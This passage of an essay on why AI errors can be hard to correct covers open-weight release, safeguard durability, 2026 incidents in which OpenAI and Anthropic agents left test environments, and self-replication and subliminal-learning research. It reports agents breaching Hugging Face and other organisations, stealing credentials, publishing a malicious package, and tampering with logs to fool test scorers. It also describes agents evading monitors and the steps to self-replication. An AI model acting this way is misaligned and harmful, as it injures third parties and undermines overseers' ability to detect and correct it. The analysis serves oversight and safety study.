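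Removing such pictures is a separate job, and much of it falls to the victim. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to delete an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms can find copies with a hash, a short code that software computes from an image. If the code of a new upload matches one on a list, the platform blocks the upload, and nobody has to store or look at the picture itself. Cropping or altering an image can defeat simple versions of this method. The method also doesn't reach copies in private messages, on people's own disks, or on sites that ignore the law. Takedowns help because fewer strangers and employers will come across the picture, but the victim can't know that every copy is gone.

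A model can retain private information from its training data. In 2023 researchers led by Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind, spent about $200 on requests to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word, some of them containing personal details. A developer that runs its own model can filter such answers or retrain the model, but it can't do either to copies of the weights that other people hold.

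### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly every tool of correction, and it helps to go through the process in order.

1. The developer uploads the weights, which are a set of large files, and anyone can download them.
2. Users store the files on their own machines, and some upload them again elsewhere. There is no list of who has a copy.
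3. The model runs on the user's computer with no connection to the developer. New system prompts and filters therefore never reach it unless the user installs them.
4. Users train the model further and publish the results, so that one release may have thousands of descendants.
5. If the developer later finds a serious fault, it can delete its own page and publish a better version. People who prefer the old version keep it.

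In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its public page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Other users soon uploaded a copy to the same hosting site. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only after finding the offender. Publishing a model removes the second condition for correction, which is that people can reach every copy.

Since nobody can patch the copies, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training by strangers, but the early results were fragile. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, examined two published methods whose inventors had reported strong resistance. Small changes to the test, such as a different random starting point, sometimes made the protection disappear. The original claims were true only of the attacks the inventors had tried.

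A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from the pre-training data and comparing the resulting models with others trained on the unfiltered data. The models had 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not visibly reduce unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pre-training.

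The researchers reported that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. It is also hard to see how filtering would work in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on better tests of safeguards. *TamperBench* compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most effective settings of each attack instead of relying on a single attempt. A safeguard that withstands a poorly tuned attack may still fail against a stronger one, so a developer who relies on a weak test may release an unsafe model that nobody can take back.

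Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff deliberately trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming that somebody else would do so later. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. This seems to me the right kind of test because it measures the model without its safeguards, but it doesn't cover better training methods that people invent after the release.

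The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate is for general ability, and the gap may be larger or smaller for a particular dangerous skill. If the gap is roughly the same across skills, a company that withdraws a closed model because of what it can do has only a few months before a similar open-weight model is available, which no one can withdraw.

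### The case for releasing weights

Supporters of open release have good answers to some of this. The first is that outsiders can study an open-weight model directly instead of relying on its developer's account, and much of the research on correction depends on that access. Both the filtering experiment and the automated retraining that Chen and colleagues carried out used models whose weights the researchers could change.

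Open-weight models also give people more secure access. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. Nobody can later take the model away from them. Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, while users of an open-weight model would have kept working.

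The argument is also about power. If a few companies host every capable model, they and their governments decide what everyone else may do with those models. An owner who can correct a model centrally can also censor it, raise its price or slant its answers. Many people would rather accept some uncorrectable copies than trust one owner with every copy, and I don't think evidence about safeguards can settle this disagreement.

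The harm from releasing a model's weights also depends on how much the release adds to existing dangers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government watch for signs of greater risk. This was reasonable for the models of the time. But a government that waits for clear evidence of danger can restrict only later releases, because people will already have downloaded the model that proved dangerous.

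### The removal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a closed model, so OpenAI could switch it off for everyone, but its users made that difficult. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 wrote differently, while others described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and he later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on.

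OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o six months later, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though with hundreds of millions of users, that was several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but the company went ahead.

People who rely on a chatbot for company can suffer when it vanishes overnight, and a company that encouraged the attachment has some duty to end it carefully. Yet the warmth those users wanted to keep is very close to what the plaintiffs in the lawsuits describe as the defect. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, and OpenAI had already made the mistake of relying on it with the thumbs-up signal in April 2025.

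The reversal in August also kept GPT-4o in service for another six months. Bowen Wan's parents say that during that period, over roughly 25 days in January and February 2026, the model planned her withdrawal from medication. Their allegations are unproven, and another model might have given her the same advice. But if they are true, the harm from the delay was worse than the inconvenience OpenAI was trying to spare its customers.

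## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about recovery?

In 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models entered other organisations' computer systems without either company intending it, mainly during model testing or training. The companies have since published enough detail to show how long people took to notice and what they could put right afterwards.

The table lists four cases and their detection lags. All dates are in 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found the intruders before OpenAI did, so that case has two lags.

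| Case | Act | Discovery | Disclosure | Containment | Detection lag | What nobody could restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 13 July at Hugging Face; 20–29 July at OpenAI | About 2 days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI | Secrecy of four private code repositories and some data |
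| OpenAI agents in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | Date unclear | 6 to 11 weeks | Secrecy of any records the agents read |
| Claude models in three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July to those Anthropic could reach; 30 July to the public | 23 July, when Anthropic stopped the tests | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Secrecy of the data Claude reached |
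| OpenAI research model in training | 20 September | Apparently the same day | 25 September | 20 September | Apparently under a day | Nothing known outside OpenAI |

The dates for the incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, have weaker support than the others, which come mostly from the developers. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced that OpenAI agents entered the national health data portal without authorisation in June. If the access took place on 18 June and OpenAI learned of it in August, nobody responded for at least six weeks, and the government did not hear of it until 10 September.

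### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of what followed. The agents left the test environment to look for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, collected credentials such as access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

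The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents inside the company's own network, and staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. By then the intrusion had been over for a week.

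Hugging Face could issue new credentials and OpenAI could rebuild its machines, but neither company could make the downloaded code private again. One agent also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anybody could have read them. The practical loss may be small, since the agents were looking for test answers, not code to sell.

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's nine-day lag depends on where the count starts. According to its report, the first post on an unsanctioned message board where agents shared information appeared on 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test run, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it.

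A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline on 5 July and repaired it. They restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI therefore had more than six weeks between the first sighting and the intrusion, including two weeks after the alert on 27 June. If the on-call staff count as people able to respond, there was no detection lag in the usual sense, because they had noticed the problem but misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

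The independent review covers little of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the evidence for the missed warnings of May and June is OpenAI's own account. A company has little reason to invent such mistakes, though it may have left some out.

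In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents on the message board that week at about 1,200. Some of them tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring program would accept their cheating. They were trying to fool the scorer, not investigators, but investigators also rely on logs to work out what happened, so an agent that can alter them can make the dates in any table like the one above unreliable.

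### Anthropic's search of its own records

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the machines were connected, and Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise.

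In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained one company's credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data in four runs. It kept going even after it had identified the target as real in its written reasoning. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

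Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted the search. The earliest incidents date from April, and until the discovery weeks later, the victims had no reason to replace the credentials Claude had taken.

A press report claimed that one Claude task "could not be aborted". Anthropic's account of 30 July contains no such event. It describes tests that nobody was monitoring closely in real time, which Anthropic was able to halt on the first day of its review. "Could not be aborted" might mean that an operator had no working stop control, or that a model resisted being stopped. Engineers can quickly fix a missing control, while resistance would be a fault in the model. Anthropic's account does not suggest that a model resisted being stopped, and it reports that none of the models deliberately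 tried to escape the test environment.

Anthropic's first search covered only cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. A wider search later found a fourth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

### Pauses and new monitoring

OpenAI first responded in July by blocking the test from running, cutting its research machines off from outside networks and, on 25 July, stopping all training and use of the research model. In August it described pausing the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code, and acknowledged great cost and delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs were continuing on 18 August while the largest planned ones remained on hold.

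OpenAI restored access in stages. It brought back a more limited way of running code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Safety research moved to the secured machines first.

The company also expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Automated monitors look for problems such as deception or attempts to bypass a safeguard, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

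OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. It made that estimate already knowing what to look for, and an alert helps only if people act on it. The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor, because it reverses the judgement made on 27 June. Work now stops after an unexplained alarm unless someone can show that the alarm is harmless.

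Anthropic went further and automated the first decision to intervene. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm loses one test run, which is far less harmful than the theft of a stranger's credentials.

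Despite the July repairs, OpenAI had to pause again in September after a research model gained limited internet access during training. The company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

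That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its reported length puts its start on 20 September. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and judged that it had been met.

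Before restarting, OpenAI moved training into offline environments and had teams of its own agents try to break out. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

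On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

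### Disclosures since the start of October

The number of known cases has grown mainly because people are searching old records. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data and has found nothing worse than the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has said the review could take months.

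Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious behaviour during both testing and everyday internal work. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved sites run by US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders can't check this because it does not name the organisations, partly at their request.

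The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, traced unauthorised edits to OpenAI agents after it began checking its own systems. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that these were test edits that readers never saw. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May. The foundation did not name this possible cause until October. Bots had produced 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic in 2025, so the agents' requests would not have stood out.

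Anonymising data can make a leak harder to repair. Sözcü reports that agents in OpenAI's research environment posted 53 images to outside hosting sites. ChatGPT users had uploaded the images, and OpenAI had included them in training data. The sites did not list them publicly, but anyone with the direct address could open them. OpenAI worked with the sites to take them down, though some stayed online for a while. It has not made clear whether they were private photographs or AI-generated pictures. To protect users' privacy from its staff, OpenAI had removed the information linking each image to an account, so it could not tell the owners about the leak.

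### How the conditions for correction fared

The first of the six conditions for correction, noticing and tracing the fault, was the hardest to meet. Hugging Face noticed the intruders but could not trace them to OpenAI. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave for weeks but had not connected this to any outside harm. The victims of Anthropic's agents did not notice anything wrong.

The developers could reach every copy of their models because they all ran on machines the developers controlled. Even so, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has set up. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The day before, agents running on a different model had used leftovers from earlier runs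 to regain administrator access. OpenAI eventually rebuilt the affected machines and storage.

These incidents barely tested whether a sound fallback exists. The models were mostly in development, no customer depended on them, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products from the Hugging Face incident. A hospital that ran its appointments through the same agents would have found it much harder to switch them off for two weeks.

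OpenAI became more willing to act after the harm became public. In June its staff let a single test run continue, although stopping it would have meant giving up very little. From July the company accepted long delays to its main research, and in September it gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Publicity may explain part of this change, but the company had also learned how capable the agents were.

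A later dispute raises doubts about how freely staff can pass on warnings. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on confidential information. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but outside reviews depend on employees being willing to talk to reviewers.

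OpenAI's account of the shutdown describes no agent trying to prevent it. The agents were trying to get high scores on a test, and the evidence doesn't show how they would have behaved if staying in operation had helped them do so.

The harm was corrected faster than it spread only in a weak sense, because the correction came from outside the companies whose agents caused it. Hugging Face cut off the intruders, and the package registry removed Claude's malicious software. OpenAI started containment a week after the intrusion ended, and Anthropic began its search months after its earliest incident. Outside defenders were fast enough against agents looking for test answers, but an agent trying to do as much damage as possible in the same two days could have left Hugging Face with far more to repair.

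### Undetected cases

In the cases reported so far, people eventually stopped the activity. That is encouraging, but undiscovered incidents go unreported, so the success rate looks higher and the lags look shorter than they are.

Invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose one incident happens each month for a year. People discover half of them within a week and the other half after 18 months (78 weeks). Someone who draws up a table at the end of the year will list six incidents, each with a lag of about one week. The true average is about 40 weeks:

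$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 6 \times 78}{12} = 39.5$$

The real table has the same bias, and nobody knows how strong it is. Its longest lags, Anthropic's and perhaps Medicare's, came to light in July and August, after companies had started to look back through their records. OpenAI had not finished its review when it reported a count of 100 organisations, so the slowest discoveries may still be to come.

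The searches also depend on stored records. Both companies could review months of activity because the agents had run on the companies' own systems. If a stranger runs an agent on a downloaded open-weight model, the model's developer has no transcript to search, and the victim may be the only person able to notice the incident.

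## Which features of a system put its errors beyond repair?

In the incidents of 2026, the developers could stop their agents because every copy ran on machines they controlled, and stopping them was acceptable because no customer depended on the work. A different system, or the same system in a different setting, might have neither advantage. Four of the six conditions for correction can fail even if the developer is willing to act and the system does not resist.

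| Condition for correction | Feature of the system that would break it | Feature of the setting that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach every copy | It can copy itself to machines its developer doesn't control | Poor security lets thieves take the weights, or the developer publishes them |
| People notice and trace the fault | It passes the fault on through training data that looks harmless | AI does so much of the development that people can't follow it |
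| A sound fallback exists | None needed, since even a system that works well can have this effect | People have lost the skill, or nobody has maintained the older system |
| The fix outpaces the harm | Its copies multiply quickly | Responders can remove only a limited number each day |

A developer can change a feature of the system by training the model differently, and the change applies wherever the new version runs. Features of the setting depend on who uses the system and how well they prepare. The same model could therefore be easy to correct in one hospital and almost impossible in another.

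### Systems that copy themselves

A developer that keeps a model's weights private could still lose control of the model if it copied itself to other computers. To do that without human help, the model would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run on, install itself on them and keep its access.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that cover these four steps. One test is to pass the identity checks that financial companies apply to new customers, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

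The UK AI Security Institute considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. It ran its tests in isolated environments and simulated outside services where it could. The models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. A model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate, but the institute does not claim that a model able to do them all could complete the whole sequence. A perfect score also wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate, and the institute had seen no model try without prompting.

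Invented numbers show how much the weak steps matter. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finding money, 80% of renting a computer, 40% of installing itself and 30% of staying there unnoticed. Its chance of completing all four is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.09$$

If it could try 20 times with no penalty for failure, however, its chance of succeeding at least once would be $1 - (1 - 0.0864)^{20} \approx 0.84$. In practice a suspended account or a refused payment may alert somebody, so 0.84 is too high wherever people are watching. Much of the protection comes from people noticing failed attempts, and less from the difficulty of any single attempt.

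The institute's results cover models released up to October 2025, and models have improved since. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which an open-weight model produced a working copy of itself in 9 of the 47 runs where it did not refuse.

If a developer loses control of copies of its model, someone else may still be able to shut them down. The strongest models need a lot of specialised hardware, which somebody has to pay for, and a cloud company can close the account. People lose this way of correcting errors only if the copies run on machines whose owners don't know about them or don't want to help.

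### Stolen weights

A developer can't correct a stolen copy of its model, just as it can't correct copies of an open-weight model, though theft gives fewer people access than publication does. But the developer may not know about the theft, and so may wrongly believe it has corrected every copy.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, argues in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that weak security could also stop a developer from slowing down. Suppose a company trains a very powerful model and sees signs that it is dangerous. The company would want to hold the model back while its researchers looked for a solution, which could take months. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the model, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen in that time. A rival state could then carry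 on with the same model. According to Patel's summary, the company could no longer slow down, even if it saw its models going wrong, because doing so would put the rival ahead.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano concludes that companies should pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. The aim is to have good enough security and governance to stop later, when stopping matters more. A pause now would also be safer in one respect, because a thief would get a less dangerous model.

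The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that model theft could be a serious problem but thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up during a pause. If he is right, a company with good security could accept a long delay. It seems impossible to him to protect a model from theft by a state once it runs in several cloud companies' data centres around the world, whereas a model that stays inside the company has at least some chance. By that reasoning, a company is in a much better position if it finds a fault before release than if it finds it after the model has become a commercial success.

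Outsiders can't easily check how weak the companies' security is. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, but those flaws are little evidence about its defences against spies. A thief would need enough computing power to run a stolen model, and more to improve it, so some thefts would do limited damage.

Christiano's forecasts of when this will matter are personal judgements. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published in September, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two months later he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The argument about theft doesn't depend on these figures, because it applies whenever a company wants to hold back a model it can't guard.

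### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Companies increasingly use AI systems to develop new ones. In the automated retraining experiment described earlier, for example, one Claude model chose the examples that corrected another. *AI #193*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Christiano thinks data from Anthropic and METR are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in six to twelve months. Most of the data are Anthropic's own, although METR examined them and found that they matched the noisy results of public benchmarks.

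Christiano also expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports. Developers would then have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. If the reviewing systems shared a fault with the model under review, they might not report it.

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggested that a model could hand on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with small open-weight models:

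1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model, usually an identical copy of the teacher without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

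Nief and colleagues trained each student, a small model called Qwen2.5, on 10,000 lists of numbers, then asked it 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the share rose as high as 50.4%, though nobody reading the numbers would have guessed why.

The effect turned out to be fragile. Much depended on the training method. Engineers often retrain a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is cheaper than adjusting every weight. A layer's weights form a table, $W_0$. LoRA leaves this table alone and learns two much thinner ones, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

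$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$, the rank, is the width of the thin tables, and $\alpha$ is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 contain 64,000 in total. Nief and colleagues found that the student picked up the trait only at intermediate ranks. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. They infer that at some ranks, the easiest way to match the teacher's numbers with such a small addition is to reproduce its preference too.

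The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that chose wolves 50.4% of the time did so with the system prompt from its training. It chose them 19.9% of the time with a ChatGPT system prompt and 12.9% with none. Another open-weight model, Llama 3.1, did not show the effect.

These results make it less likely that a company would accidentally pass on a fault when training a new model from scratch, since that adjusts every weight. But Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's retraining service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues can't say whether their explanation covers those models.

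Because the preference depends on the prompt, testers can also miss it. A student model trained with the ChatGPT system prompt chose wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's own. A tester who used only Qwen's prompt would have concluded that the model had no preference for wolves.

A later paper, *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), found the effect in models that process images, and found that it grows as the student trains on more of the teacher's data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students that shared the teacher's base model often acquired the teacher's bias from number sequences, though neither a person nor an AI judge could see more than a trace of the bias in them. Companies often build several models on the same base model.

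In a related effect, phantom transfer, a model picks up a bias from ordinary text even though researchers have removed every explicit reference to it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, report that in earlier work no defence based on inspecting or filtering the data reliably caught it, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their method converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts the equivalent for clean passages, and compares the difference with a vocabulary of possible topics. It identified the topic with a score of 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. So a developer that keeps good records of its training data's sources has a better chance of tracing a fault.

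In the study by Nief and colleagues, the teacher models had been told to adopt a simple preference, and it passed through only one step, from teacher to student. A serious fault in a leading model might not spread this way. If one did, it would undermine the simplest correction, which is rolling back to an earlier model. Suppose a company uses model A to write training data for model B, and B to write data for model C. Testers then find a fault in C that began in A. Rolling back to B doesn't remove the fault, and neither does filtering B's data for explicit mentions of it and retraining C on the rest. The company has to go back to a model from before A, if it has kept one that customers would accept.

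Speed also makes errors harder to correct. OpenAI took nearly two months to replace the rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. If automated research produced new models faster than that, a fault could reach the next generation before anyone had corrected the current one. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI could do all of the company's research within 18 months. He thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

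### Skills and older systems that decay

If a fault also affects earlier versions of a system, the fallback may be a person who used to do the job and may be out of practice.

The best-known evidence that doctors' skills decline after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Hospitals judge these doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a decline.

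In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and it covered only short periods in one country. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. Detection fell after the AI arrived, but the study can't establish that the AI caused the fall.

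A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They used a different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth, adenoma or not) of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The difference between their rates before and after AI could easily be chance.

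The two results are less contradictory than they look. Both can be expressed as an odds ratio, which is 1 if detection hasn't changed and below 1 if it has fallen. The Polish ratio is 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89, and the ratio for Norway's experienced doctors is 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The trial is also weak evidence about beginners, since three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. Both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill or no loss.

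Using AI can be sensible even if doctors lose some skill as a result. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a doctor found adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI, and now finds them in 34% with it and 22% without it. Patients are better off on average unless the AI is unavailable more than half the time. The clinic has a problem only if it has to withdraw the AI for good, because its detection rate then drops to 22% and can't return to 28% until its doctors recover their skills. In this example, the AI worked exactly as intended, but it made a fault that used to be easy to correct hard to correct.

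Older systems can decay in the same way. A hospital might hand its bookings to an AI agent and keep its old booking software as its emergency plan. Three years later, the software may have no record of the new clinics, its maker may have stopped issuing security updates, and the clerks who understood it may have retired. If the agent then failed, the hospital might borrow staff from another hospital while it rebuilt, unless every hospital in the region had also handed its bookings to an AI agent.

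### Growth that outruns removal

Whether a fix outpaces the harm depends on how fast the harm grows and how fast people can respond. An invented example makes the relationship exact. Suppose a harmful system copies itself to other computers, and the number of copies, $N$, doubles every 7 days. Once people discover it, responders can remove 20 copies a day. The number then changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{7}N - 20$$

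where $t$ is the time in days. The first term is growth, which increases with the number of copies, and the second is removal, which doesn't. They balance when

$$N = \frac{20 \times 7}{\ln 2} \approx 202$$

The responders can eventually clear all the copies if there are fewer than 202, but above that number the system adds copies faster than they can remove them. Starting from a single copy, the system reaches 202 after $7 \times \log_2 202 \approx 54$ days. Responders who cannot work faster must therefore discover it within that time.

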